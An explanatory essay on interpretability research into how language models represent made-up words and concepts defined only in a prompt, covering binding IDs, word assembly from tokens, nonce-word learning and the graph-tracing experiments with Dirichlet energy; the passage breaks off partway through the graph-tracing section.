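# How language models represent made-up words and concepts defined only in the prompt

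## Words whose meaning comes only from the prompt

A large language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Most of what it can do with a word like "strawberry" comes from the many sentences in its training text that contain the word. But people also use words in ways that no training text could have covered. A user can write "a dax is a small blue tool" and then ask which drawer the dax belongs in, or announce that Strawberry is the name of a new laptop, and a current model will usually respond sensibly. Nothing stored in the model changes, so it has to put the new meaning together while it reads, and that meaning is lost once the prompt is gone.

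Researchers who study models' internals want to know what such a temporary meaning consists of. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so researchers can compare a word's list before and after a prompt gives it a meaning. A practical worry is that some of the main tools for reading a model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, describe everything with a fixed set of concepts, which may not include a newly invented meaning.

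### How a model reads a prompt

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to whole words (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). An invented word often has no token of its own, so the model receives it as fragments, each of which appeared in other contexts in the training text.

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Words with related meanings tend to lie near each other. In the textbook's illustration, "sweet" is close to "honey" and "candy" and further from "fried". A word's *pretrained meaning* is the meaning it has in the model before the prompt adds any information about it.

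The vector then goes up through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to an earlier draft chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*. A layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total at each token position is the *residual stream*, a picture that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research articles. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

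new vector = old vector + what attention adds + what the feedforward network adds

The feedforward network works on each position separately, so only attention can carry information from one word to another. It does this through *attention heads*. A head scores the current token and every earlier one for their relevance to the current position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those tokens in those proportions. In the simplified form with which Jurafsky and Martin begin, the output at position i is

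a_i = Σ α_ij x_j, summed over all j ≤ i,

where x_j is the vector at position j and α_ij is its weight. Each layer runs several heads side by side, and different heads can pick up different kinds of relationship.

The condition j ≤ i means that heads attend only to the current and earlier positions. In "a dax is a small blue tool", the vector at "dax" cannot contain the information that a dax is a tool, because the word "tool" comes later. The definition can affect only the vectors at later positions, including the next occurrence of "dax", so the new meaning can be found only there.

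A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine what every layer and head does. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers a prompt. What the model picks up from the prompt under these conditions is called *in-context learning*. An older system, *Nonce2Vec*, introduced in *High-risk learning* (2017), instead gave a new word a vector by training further on a sentence or two at a deliberately high learning rate. It did well on definitions and less well on sentences from ordinary text. It stored the vector as a new entry in its dictionary. A present-day model has only the *in-context representation*, the word's internal vector as shaped by the prompt, which it computes anew for each prompt without adding a dictionary entry.

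### Drawing the vectors on a page

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that appears often in this research, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Nobody can view 4,096 dimensions directly, so most plots in this field come from *principal component analysis* (PCA), a method for choosing which two dimensions to draw.

Suppose there are n words with vectors h_1 to h_n, and subtract their average h̄ from each. The first principal component is the direction along which the words spread out most, that is, the unit vector v that makes

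Σ (v · (h_i − h̄))²

as large as possible. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on for the third and fourth. Each word's positions along the first two directions serve as its coordinates on the page. It is a bit like turning a wire sculpture under a lamp until its shadow is as wide as it can be.

The dots in such plots are often averages. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) averaged all the vectors for a given word within a window of 50 tokens, then ran PCA on the averages. Such an average, called a *class-mean representation*, removes whatever is peculiar to one occurrence of the word. As a result, a dot may not match any single vector inside the model.

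PCA can also mislead because two points that touch on the plot may be far apart in a direction the plot leaves out. Park and colleagues found a similar problem with the days of the week, which a model already arranges in a circle. When their prompts placed the seven days in a ring with a different order, the first two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Someone looking only at the usual two-dimensional plot would have concluded that the prompt had no effect on the representations.

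PCA can also mislead in the opposite way, because a clear shape in the first two components could be something the model never uses. PCA ranks directions by how widely the points spread along them, not by whether later layers use them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that PCA has pitfalls and back their plots with other measurements.

### Three ways for a prompt to supply a meaning

The phrase "new meanings in context" covers at least three situations, and a result about one does not necessarily hold for the others.

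The simplest case is a made-up word, or *nonce word*, that the prompt defines, such as "a dax is a small blue tool". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an early test of this with a large model. GPT-3 was given the definition of a nonexistent word, such as "Gigamuru", and asked to use it in a sentence. The test was qualitative and examined only what the model wrote, not its vectors. A definition like this relies mostly on meanings the model learned in pretraining. The model already represents "small", "blue" and "tool", so it has to combine them and attach the result to the new word.

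Some made-up words already have associations from training text, so their meaning doesn't come only from the prompt. "Wug", for example, is famous from research on child language and appears in plenty of training text. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a version of Llama-3 8B sometimes used what it had already learned about "wug". Given a sentence with "groomed" missing ("he is always well-…"), the model defined the missing word as "a type of wug". "Dax" has the same problem because psychologists also use it often and, in capitals, it is the name of the German share index.

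Real new words often reveal their meaning through their form, even more than nonce words do. In *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark of Korean neologisms, two-thirds of the institutional terms are strings of nouns whose parts supply the meaning. Showing models a sentence that used the word raised their accuracy by 13 points on the institutional terms and by 20 to 21 points on the benchmark's two other groups of words, whose form reveals less. So a model that handles a new word well may have inferred much of its meaning from the spelling. Nonce words are useful in experiments because they remove most of these clues.

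A prompt can also give a familiar word a new definition. Park and colleagues imagine telling a model that a new product called strawberry has gone on the market. Ideally, they write, the model would change its representation of the word to reflect that it no longer refers to the fruit. Unlike a nonce word, "strawberry" already has a meaning, which the model has to drop or at least keep from interfering while the conversation is about the product.

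In another *KoAGE* task, models had to identify how a neologism had been formed. Giving them the correct definition did not override their prior analysis of a familiar word. This is some evidence that old analyses are hard to change, but the task tests word formation, so I would not use it to support claims about meaning.

The barest case has no definition at all. The prompt is a string of familiar words, and the only information in it is which word follows which. Suppose that four words stand in a row, apple–car–bird–water, and that the prompt wanders back and forth along the row:

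apple car bird car apple car bird water bird car

A careful reader could work out that "car" is next to "apple" and "bird", that "apple" and "bird" are not next to each other, and that "apple" and "water" are the two ends of the row. The reader can learn nothing else from the prompt, including what an apple is in this world or whether it is anything. Reversing the row, so that "water" took the place of "apple" and "bird" the place of "car", would leave every word with the same neighbours.

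Experiments of this kind with larger invented maps, called *graph tracing*, have produced the most striking pictures in the field. Park and colleagues motivate their work with a word redefined in plain language, but the words in their experiments get new roles from order alone, a difference the strawberry example can hide. Finding that a model arranges its representations of "apple" and "sand" to fit an invented map does not show that it handles a renamed laptop the same way, or vice versa.

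### Conceptual role semantics

A list of words in a peculiar order can be taken as a test of *meaning* because of a philosophical view called conceptual role semantics, which Gilbert Harman set out under that name in 1982. On this view, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and the part it plays in thought. Block's *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997, published in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy in 1998) describes this part as the role a representation has in perception, thought and decision-making. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, to have the concept *vixen* is to be prepared to infer "vixen" from "female fox", and "mammal" from "vixen".

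Block's own example, learning physics, is closer to the experiments. He argues that "force" can't be defined without "mass", "momentum" and other related terms, so students learn the terms together by using them to solve problems. The wandering list of words is a toy version of the same situation, because "car" has a place in the row only in relation to "apple" and "bird".

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, applied the view to language models. Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, and intelligent ants might make theirs of pheromones, but we would still recognise them as stamps because a stamp is, roughly, whatever you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The concept depends much more on payment, letters and delivery than on any typical object. If that is right, they argue,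 nobody can determine what a model means by its words from its architecture, training data or training objective, and one has to examine how its internal states relate to one another. This suggests an experiment that gives some words new relations in a prompt and tests whether the vectors reflect them. Park and colleagues say that the theory inspired their task, and they cite both Harman and Block.

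How much of the theory carries over to language models is debatable. In *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, Harman (1987) insists that a concept's role includes far more than the order of words. It also includes relations to things in the world and the concept's part in perception and in reasoning that leads to action. Other versions of the theory include much less. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, takes a term's meaning to be its place in a pattern of other terms, and the word lists come closest to testing this version.

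Adjacency is a weak basis for a word's meaning, even compared with other relations between words. We can't conclude anything about birds from "bird" coming next to "car" in a list. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role traditionally requires sensitivity to inferences and to how concepts combine, and closeness between vectors is not the same as either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also cautions that two models can have similar internal geometry without being sensitive to the same property of their input.

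These objections seem to me to limit what the experiments could show about meaning in general, but they are less damaging to the experiments themselves. Because the researchers invented the structure, they know exactly what it is and can measure how well the vectors match it, which nobody can do for an everyday concept such as a postage stamp.

In Block's account, a conceptual role is a matter of a thought's effects, including the effects it would have had in other circumstances. So an arrangement of vectors that made no difference to anything the model did would not be a conceptual role, however closely it resembled the map in the prompt.

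### Two senses of "reorganisation"

Park and colleagues report that models "reorganize" their representations to fit the prompt. "Reorganize" can mean two things here, and much of the disagreement in later papers is hard to follow without distinguishing them.

In the *weak sense*, a word's vector differs from one context to another. This is true of every transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Jurafsky and Martin contrast it with older systems such as word2vec, in which "chicken" had the same vector in every context. A transformer's vector for "bank" is different after a sentence about a pond than after one about loans, because the attention heads have added different information to it. We should therefore expect "strawberry" to have a different vector in a product announcement than in a recipe, and finding that it does shows almost nothing.

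(Some philosophers might say that the weak sense is already enough for a change of meaning. If every relation a word has counts towards its meaning, then any new sentence changes the meaning a little. Block describes a way to avoid this: count only some of a word's relations as the ones that make up its meaning.)

The *strong sense* has two further requirements. First, the relations among a whole set of words must come to match a structure given in the prompt. In the row above, for example, the vector for "car" must be closer to the vectors for "apple" and "bird" than to the vector for "water", although nothing in the words' pretrained meanings would place it there. Second, the model must compute with those relations. If a researcher changed the arrangement of the vectors inside the network, the model's predictions should change in the way the new arrangement implies.

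Neither condition guarantees the other. The right shape could appear as a side effect of some other process and not affect the answer. A model could also predict a valid next word without any map, by finding an earlier "car" in the prompt and copying the word after it. A plot of the vectors is evidence about only the first condition, and a high score on the task does not by itself establish either one.

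Researchers accept reorganisation in the weak sense but disagree about the strong sense, particularly about whether the model computes with the shapes they have found.

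## How a made-up word acquires a meaning inside the model

To continue the prompt "A dax is a small blue tool. Anna put the dax in the" with "toolbox", a model has to treat the letters of "dax" as one word, connect that word with its definition, and use the definition in the next sentence. Researchers know a fair amount about how models assemble words from pieces and connect names with facts, but nearly all of it comes from experiments with real words and familiar names, so applying it to "dax" takes some inference.

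### Assembling the word from its pieces

Some models may have a single token for "Dax", but a word like "Gigamuru" is split into several, and the model can't have information about the whole word until the last one. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vector at that last token distinguishes real words from nonwords. They sampled 10,000 real English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping each in its usual part of the word, so that "ing" stayed at the end. At each layer of Llama2-7B, they classified each vector by its four nearest neighbours in a training set. Accuracy was little better than chance in the first few layers but reached 89% by layer 13 of 32. Using the second-to-last token instead gave only 61%, which suggests that the model detects the end of a familiar word and isn't just reacting to tokens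 that often occur together.

The vector at a word's last token can also stand in for the word. Kaplan and colleagues instructed the model to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word with its last-token vector from an earlier run. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. They propose that attention first gathers the pieces of the word at the last token, and the feedforward network then retrieves the whole word from a kind of inner lexicon. If they are right, the network has no entry to retrieve for a nonce word.

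Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, dispute the retrieval step. They used *activation patching*, which means running a model on two inputs, copying an internal vector from one run into the other, and checking what changes. Their inputs were common words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, which they forced it to split. Some splits succeed, such as "po" and "or", which give a vector very close to the one for the intact word "poor". Others fail, such as "err" and "or", whose vector doesn't closely match the one for "error". When Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output from a successful run into a failed one with the same last piece, the result moved an average of 53% of the way towards the successful run's word. When the two runs shared the first piece but not the last, copying the attention output moved the result 1% of the way, and copying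 the feedforward output moved it 53%. So attention brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the feedforward network combines it with the last one.

They then strengthened and weakened the feedforward output. The quality of the resulting word changed smoothly, with no threshold at which the word suddenly appeared, and they take this to rule out the model looking up a stored entry. If they are right, a model can produce a blended vector for any string of pieces, including "Gigamuru", without already having an entry for it. Both stages appeared in all twelve models they tested, mostly within the first third of the layers.

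Their method can't confirm this for nonce words, because it scores a split word by comparing it with the intact word, and a nonce word has no intact version inside the model. Busigin and Pinter say that the method can't score even ordinary words that are always split, such as technical terms and many proper names. At most, one can infer that by the middle layers the vector for the last piece of "Gigamuru" blends the word's pieces and probably differs from the vectors of known words.

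### A copy of the definition or a pointer to it

When the model reaches the second "dax" in the prompt, its attention heads could copy the content of the definition into the word's vector, so that later layers could read from this vector alone that a dax is a small blue tool. Alternatively, the vector could hold only a pointer, a tag that matches a tag on the definition, and the model could fetch the content when it needs it. If the model copies the content, measurements should show the vector for "dax" moving towards the vectors of other tools. If it uses a pointer, the vector needn't move in any direction that looks meaningful, even if the model answers every question about daxes correctly.

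The best evidence for pointers comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. A typical prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to say which city Bob lives in, so it must keep Bob together with Thailand and apart from France. Psychologists call this the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives the two members of a pair a shared tag, a *binding ID*, and that it does so by simple addition:

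vector at the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

vector at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g depend only on the specific name or country, and b(k) and c(k) only on the pair it belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches the tag on "Bob".

If this is right, a researcher should be able to swap the tags while leaving the names and countries alone. Nobody can observe c(0) and c(1) separately, but the swap requires only their difference. Feng and Steinhardt estimated it from 500 samples by subtracting the average vector of a country in first place from the average vector of a country in second place, so that the countries cancelled out. They added this difference to the vector at "France" and subtracted it from the vector at "Thailand". LLaMA-30b answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly before the change and 0% to 3% afterwards,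 because it now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags brought accuracy back to at least 97%, as expected, because the two changes undo each other. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

The tags also seem to be general-purpose. In a version with three people, where chance is 33%, tags estimated from the capitals task gave 88% accuracy, and tags estimated from a task about who likes which fruit gave 80%. This makes it more plausible that a model would also use them for "dax".

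This result may not carry over to made-up words. The names in these prompts are familiar, and each name and country is a single token, whereas a definition spreads its content over several. Feng and Steinhardt also tried a task in which each person came with a whole biography. Replacing one token's vector didn't replace the biography, because many tokens held parts of it. A definition such as "a small blue tool" is more like one of these biographies than like "France".

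A bigger difficulty is that "Alice" comes before "France", so its vector could not have contained "France" under any theory, just as the vector at the first "dax" can't contain "tool". Deciding the matter would require examining the vector at the next mention of the name, in the question, but Feng and Steinhardt made their changes only in the part of the prompt before the question.

They did find that the model, tulu-13b, copied content in a multiple-choice task where each line of the prompt paired a letter with an answer, such as "A: Negative". Two prompts could contain the same answer "Negative" with different letters in front of it. Copying just the vectors at "ative" and the space after it from one prompt into the other made the model switch letters almost every time. The text at those two positions was identical in both prompts, so their vectors must have held the letter as well. This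 is possible because the letter comes before the answer. Similarly, in "a small blue tool is called a dax", the description comes before the made-up word, so the model could put the content into the vector at the first "dax". It is unknown whether models do this with definitions.

#### What the pointer consists of

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), a later study of the tags, argues that the vectors contain an ordering ID, meaning an item's place in the sequence of items, and that changing this ID changes which attribute the model retrieves. This need not conflict with an experiment in which Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of two names' vectors and saw almost no change in the answers, because they moved vectors that the model had already computed. If a vector already contained "second in the list", that information would have moved with it.

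Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order is only part of the story. In one of their examples, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model has to say what Tim loves. They ran a second prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. Then they copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. What the model says next depends on what the vector was carrying:

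- If it carried a position ("the second pair"), the answer should be "jam".
- If it carried the word from the question ("Ann"), the answer should be "ale".
- If it carried a direct pointer to the item it had been about to name, the answer should be "pie".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three routes in nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 pairs in the prompt, position determined the answer for pairs at the beginning and end of the list. For pairs in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relied more on the other two routes. A simple simulation that combined all three reproduced the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

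For nonce words, this suggests that the order of the word and its definition matters. When a prompt says "a dax is a small blue tool" and then asks what a dax is, the model can use the word itself to find the definition, because information about "dax" can travel forward to "tool". When the prompt asks which word means a small blue tool, the model needs the direct pointer, because information about "tool" can't travel back to "dax". In a glossary of 20 invented words, the model might also make more mistakes on words in the middle than on those at either end. These predictions are based on experiments with prompts about people and their favourite foods, and would be easy to test on invented words.

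#### The missing measurement

A researcher could define a made-up word in a sentence, use it again, and measure its vector at the second use. Comparing "a dax is a small blue tool" with "a dax is a sour fruit" would show whether the two vectors move towards those for tools and fruit respectively. To test whether the model uses what the vector contains, the researcher could copy the vector from the fruit prompt into the tool prompt and prevent later positions from attending to the definition. If the model then treated the dax as a fruit, that information would have to come from the copied vector.

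Studies of this kind are hard to find, though some may exist. The nearest is probably *Before the Word* (2026), which examines small models' internal states after they read a definition-style description. Its 200 items are ordinary concrete nouns, and it tests whether the state after the description contains information about the noun's name. The model therefore already knows the word being described, which wouldn't be true of a made-up word like "dax". The paper also explicitly makes no claim about meaning or content. The graph-tracing experiments don't show how a definition gives a word meaning either, because their prompts contain no definitions.

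The binding experiments therefore favor the pointer hypothesis for names and short facts, but the question is still open for made-up words defined in the prompt. The answer may also differ between layers, since a model could use a pointer in lower layers to find the definition and then store the definition's content in the word's vector in higher layers.

### What models do with new words

Behavioural tests are more common. They can show that a model has picked up something about a new word, but they can't distinguish a copied definition from a pointer, because both would produce the same answers.

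The most systematic text-based training method is Minnow, introduced in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*. In each training episode, the model sees five sentences that use the same word, with the word replaced by a placeholder. For "ski", the sentences might include "Susie learned to ___ last winter" and "People ___ on tall mountains where there's lots of snow". The model learns to predict each sentence from the ones before it. Because all new words share one placeholder, the model can't store anything about a particular word in the placeholder and has to infer the word's meaning from the sentences in each episode.

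The researchers gave the model four words that had been absent from training, each with four example sentences, and asked which of the words a further sentence belonged to. Small models trained from scratch on a few million words, roughly what a child hears in a year, got 72% right on speech addressed to children and 77% on a more mixed collection. Llama-3 8B, which was trained on vastly more text, scored 71% and 78%, and chance is 25%. So learning words from context doesn't require an enormous amount of training text, at least when the training targets that skill.

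The researchers also used Minnow to improve Llama-3 8B. They trained only the vectors for two special tokens, the placeholder and a separator between sentences. Accuracy on the mixed collection rose from 78% to 87%. In a harder test, a single sentence showed whether each of two new words was, for example, a noun or a verb, and the model had to match an unrelated sentence to the right word. Training raised accuracy on this test from 64% to 83%; guessing would give 50%.

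The layers that process the text were the same before and after, so the original model must already have had most of the machinery for inferring a word's role. A better starting vector let it use that machinery more reliably. Part of the gain may also have come about because the unmodified model had no practice with the format and received "dax" as its placeholder, which has associations of its own.

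The models' definitions suggest a fairly coarse grasp of meaning. One sentence described a collector who inspected an antique watch and sighed that it was a "___". The improved model defined the missing word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". The real word was "swiz", a deception or trick, so the model captured the fakeness but missed the intent to deceive. However, the sentence contains little evidence of intent, and a human reader might well have written the same definition.

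A definition in the prompt seems to make up for a lack of training exposure. In *KoAGE*, models given definitions did better on Korean words coined after their training data ended than on older words. This may be partly because the older words' existing meanings interfered, though the two sets could also differ in difficulty.

#### New names for old things

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examine how an object's existing name can interfere with a new one. They tested five vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on pictures of 90 objects. A third of the objects were familiar, such as a chair, a third combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, and a third resembled nothing in the world. Each object had a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for the chair. The researchers gave each model a picture of an object with its new name,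 along with four other captioned pictures. The model then had to fill in the name for an altered picture of the same object.

All five models used the made-up name least often for familiar objects and most often for entirely new ones, with the combinations in between. GPT-4o Mini was especially likely to keep saying "chair". Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity, children's tendency to assume that a thing has only one name and to attach a new word to whatever they can't yet name. The three open models also assigned consistently low probability to the made-up names of familiar objects, so the pattern doesn't depend only on which word each model happened to write.

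I am less sure that it counts as a failure to learn, because the prompt asked which name best described the picture, and "chair" accurately describes a chair. A model could have recorded that this chair is also a blomwich and still preferred the common word. The models in the study are also well behind current ones.

Some of what looks like a learned word may be a general tendency to agree. In the same study, Tür and colleagues asked models and 30 people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that an altered object could keep its nonce name. When an object had lost many of its parts, people's average rating fell below 3, while most models stayed between 4 and 6. The researchers also showed one model, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same name. It gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases.

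A stricter test would check for *property inheritance*, for example whether a model told that a dax is a bird concludes that it has feathers. Tür and colleagues cite *Wugnectives* (2026) as a study of what models infer about invented entities, but neither their experiments nor Minnow's test inheritance. Feng and Steinhardt come closer with a task about people. Their prompt says that Elizabeth lives in the capital city of France and later that the person living in Paris likes tan. LLaMA-65b correctly inferred which colour Elizabeth likes about three-quarters of the time. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the binding tags, accuracy fell to about a quarter, so the inference depended on the binding. A pointer can evidently support reasoning as well as recall, at least for familiar names.

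### Symbols with no meaning of their own

A model can also use a new symbol correctly without giving the symbol itself much of a meaning. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Algebra*, studied this by training transformers from scratch on a kind of arithmetic that uses finite groups, which are finite sets of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The hours on a clock form a group under addition, and so do the rotations and reflections of a square when performed one after another. In each problem, Todd and colleagues assigned letters to the elements at random, so "g" might be the identity, the element that leaves everything unchanged, in one problem and a quarter turn in the next. The model therefore couldn't learn anything about "g" that held across problems and had to work from the facts in the prompt, such as "gh = k".

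The models reached almost perfect accuracy on problems they hadn't seen and also did well on unfamiliar groups. Todd and colleagues then looked for the methods the models used, the simplest of which is copying. If the prompt contains "ab = c", a single attention head finds that fact and copies the answer. If it contains only "ba = c", the same head copies that answer, which is a reasonable guess but wrong in groups where order matters.

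For facts that involve the identity, one process raises the probability of both letters in the question, and another lowers the probability of the letter already known to be the identity. This leaves the other letter, which is the right answer because combining the identity with any element gives that element back.

One method works by elimination. Suppose a group has only the elements p, q and r, and the prompt says that qp = q and qq = r. In a group, combining q with different elements always gives different results, so qr can't be q or r and must be p. The models kept track of which letters belonged to the same group and removed the ones that the facts ruled out.

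Together with a harder method based on associativity, these methods could solve 90.4% of the training problems and 84.7% of the new ones, within two to three percentage points of the models' own scores. Similar scores alone would not prove that the models used these methods, but Todd and colleagues also traced the copying and identity methods to particular attention heads and changed the models' behaviour by intervening on their internal states.

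Researchers studying arithmetic in which each token has a fixed meaning had earlier found that models arrange numbers in geometric patterns such as circles. Todd and colleagues found that their models instead relied on relations between the symbols in the prompt. To compute an answer involving "g", a model can use the facts about "g" directly, without first building a vector that sums up its role. This resembles the pointer hypothesis, except that a set of facts takes the place of a definition.

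It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models, because the models in the study were trained only on this task and had no word meanings to draw on. "A dax is a small blue tool" connects the new word with three concepts that a large language model already represents, whereas "gh = k" connects three symbols that had no prior meaning. Still, the study shows that correct use of a symbol is weak evidence that the symbol's vector contains its meaning.

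### Putting the meaning into a stored vector

Older systems didn't leave room for this uncertainty, because they computed a vector for each new word outside the model and saved it. Nonce2Vec did so by further training. *A La Carte Embedding* (2018) replaced the training with a single multiplication:

vector of the new word = A × (sum of the vectors of the words in its definition)

The matrix A is the same for every word. The researchers fitted it on words whose vectors they already had, so that it turned the summed vectors of a word's contexts into the word's own vector. A plain sum is a poor substitute for that vector, partly because common words like "the" and "of" dominate it, and A corrects for this. *Learning Semantic Representations for Novel Words* (2018) added spelling information by combining a vector based on fragments of the word with one based on its context.

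These systems had a clear standard of success. A common test used 300 "nonces" that were actually real words with definitions. Researchers treated each word as unknown, computed a vector from its definition, and compared it with the vector already learned for that word from a large body of text. A made-up word like "dax" has no such reference vector, so it is harder to say what a good in-context representation of it would look like in a present-day model.

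Researchers can still insert a vector for a new word into a present-day model by hand. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* to study how models choose between "a" and "an". They first found a direction in the space of token vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound, even when the spelling is misleading, as in "hour" and "university". They then made up 500 vectors that resembled those of ordinary words and varied only how far each one lay along that direction. As they moved the vectors towards the vowel side, three small models switched from "a" to "an" before the made-up token. A single direction can therefore determine which article a model uses before a word it has never encountered. The prompts did not define these tokens, and the result concerns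 only the form of a word.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, added new words to a model and trained only the words' vectors, using examples of preferred responses. One word stood for a constraint on the length of an answer, another for diversity among answers, and a third for what the model itself treats as a good answer. When a user put one of these words into an ordinary prompt, the model's responses changed accordingly. The researchers hope that people and machines could use such words to refer to concepts that human language lacks.

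This approach, called *neologism learning*, is almost the opposite of defining a dax in a prompt. Training stores the new meaning in the word's own input vector, where it is present from the start and remains available in every later prompt. The method's success shows that a transformer can use a meaning stored in one vector, but it doesn't show that a model stores a meaning this way when it reads a definition.

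## The graph-tracing experiments

Graph-tracing experiments measure word vectors directly, which most studies of made-up words do not. Park and colleagues placed familiar words on an invented map, gave a model a long record of moves around it, and tracked how each word's vector changed as the record grew.

### The maps and the prompts

The maps are graphs. A graph consists of *nodes* and of *edges*, which connect pairs of nodes, and here every node is a word. The paper's main example is a grid of sixteen words, shown here with its rows and columns swapped, which leaves every word's neighbours the same:

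```
apple   house   box     rock
bird    milk    sand    math
car     plane   sun     code
egg     opera   mango   phone
```

The 24 edges connect horizontal and vertical neighbours. "Milk" has four neighbours ("bird", "house", "plane" and "sand"), "bird" has three, and "apple", in the corner, has two. Park and colleagues picked words with no obvious connection and arranged them at random, so a model can't predict the layout from the words' usual meanings.

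The prompt records a random walk on the grid, which starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour. One walk begins "apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera". The longest walks used to make the paper's pictures have 1,400 words. Every word is a single token, so the model doesn't have to combine several tokens to represent it.

Park and colleagues also used a ring of ten words. The prompts for it list random pairs of neighbours, such as "apple, banana" and "orange, onion", instead of walks. The words are all fruits and vegetables, and the model already represents some of them as related, but their arrangement on the ring doesn't follow those relationships. A third map is a honeycomb of 30 words, where each word has at most three neighbours.

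Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. For the best-known pictures, Park and colleagues ran PCA on the class-mean representations after layer 26. Some words contribute more occurrences to these averages than others, because a long walk visits each word in proportion to its number of neighbours. The 50-token window contains about four occurrences of "milk" and two of "apple" on average, and sometimes no "apple". To make sure every word appeared, they ran a batch of walks, one starting from each word.

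The exact averaging method seems to matter little. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, by jackransome, reports an independent replication that averaged the last four occurrences of each word and left out words that had not yet appeared. The plots were more stable and still showed the grid. Another replication, in Arditi's blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026), averaged over the last 200 positions and also recovered the grid.

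### Scoring the predictions

The model's task is to predict the next word of the walk. Since the walk is random, there is no single right answer, and Park and colleagues instead measured *rule-following accuracy*, the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours of the current word:

accuracy at step t = Σ p(w | the walk so far), summed over all neighbours w of the current word.

Suppose the walk has reached "apple" and the model gives the neighbouring words "bird" and "house" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Its accuracy at that step is 0.8, and the other 0.2 is on words the walk can't reach in one move. Words on the grid have three neighbours on average, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all sixteen words would average 3/16, or about 19%.

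This measure is lenient. At "apple", a model can score 100% by putting all its probability on "bird" and none on "house", even though both are neighbours. On a walk, it could even score 100% without knowing the map, by always predicting the previous word, which is always a neighbour of the current one. Llama evidently doesn't do this, since its accuracy starts low and takes a long time to rise.

### Dirichlet energy

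To find out whether the vectors match the map, Park and colleagues needed a number that describes the whole arrangement, including the dimensions that a plot leaves out. They chose *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², summed over all edges (i, j),

where h_i is the class-mean representation of word i. (Their own formula sums over ordered pairs and so counts every edge twice, which doubles the result but changes nothing else.) If neighbours on the map have similar vectors, the energy is low.

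Take a ring of four words, apple–fig–pear–onion and back to apple, and suppose that their vectors lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the words go round the square in the order of the ring, each edge of the ring is a side of the square. If "fig" and "pear" swap places, two of the edges become diagonals, which have a squared length of 2:

| Edge of the ring | Words in ring order | "Fig" and "pear" swapped |
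|---|---|---|
| apple–fig | 1 | 2 |
| fig–pear | 1 | 1 |
| pear–onion | 1 | 2 |
| onion–apple | 1 | 1 |
| **Energy** | **4** | **6** |

The energy is lower when the square matches the ring, but it also falls when the whole square shrinks. With sides of length ½, the wrong order has an energy of 1.5, compared with 4 for the right order on the larger square. If all four words have the same vector, the energy is zero, the lowest possible value, even though the vectors contain no information about the map. This is called the *trivial minimum*.

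A common remedy is to divide the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, not just neighbours. The square has four sides of squared length 1 and two diagonals of squared length 2, so this sum is 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 for either order. The normalised energy is then 4/8 = 0.5 for the right order and 6/8 = 0.75 for the wrong one. Shrinking the square no longer lowers the energy, because it reduces both sums by the same factor. If all the vectors coincide, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) normalise this way in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*.

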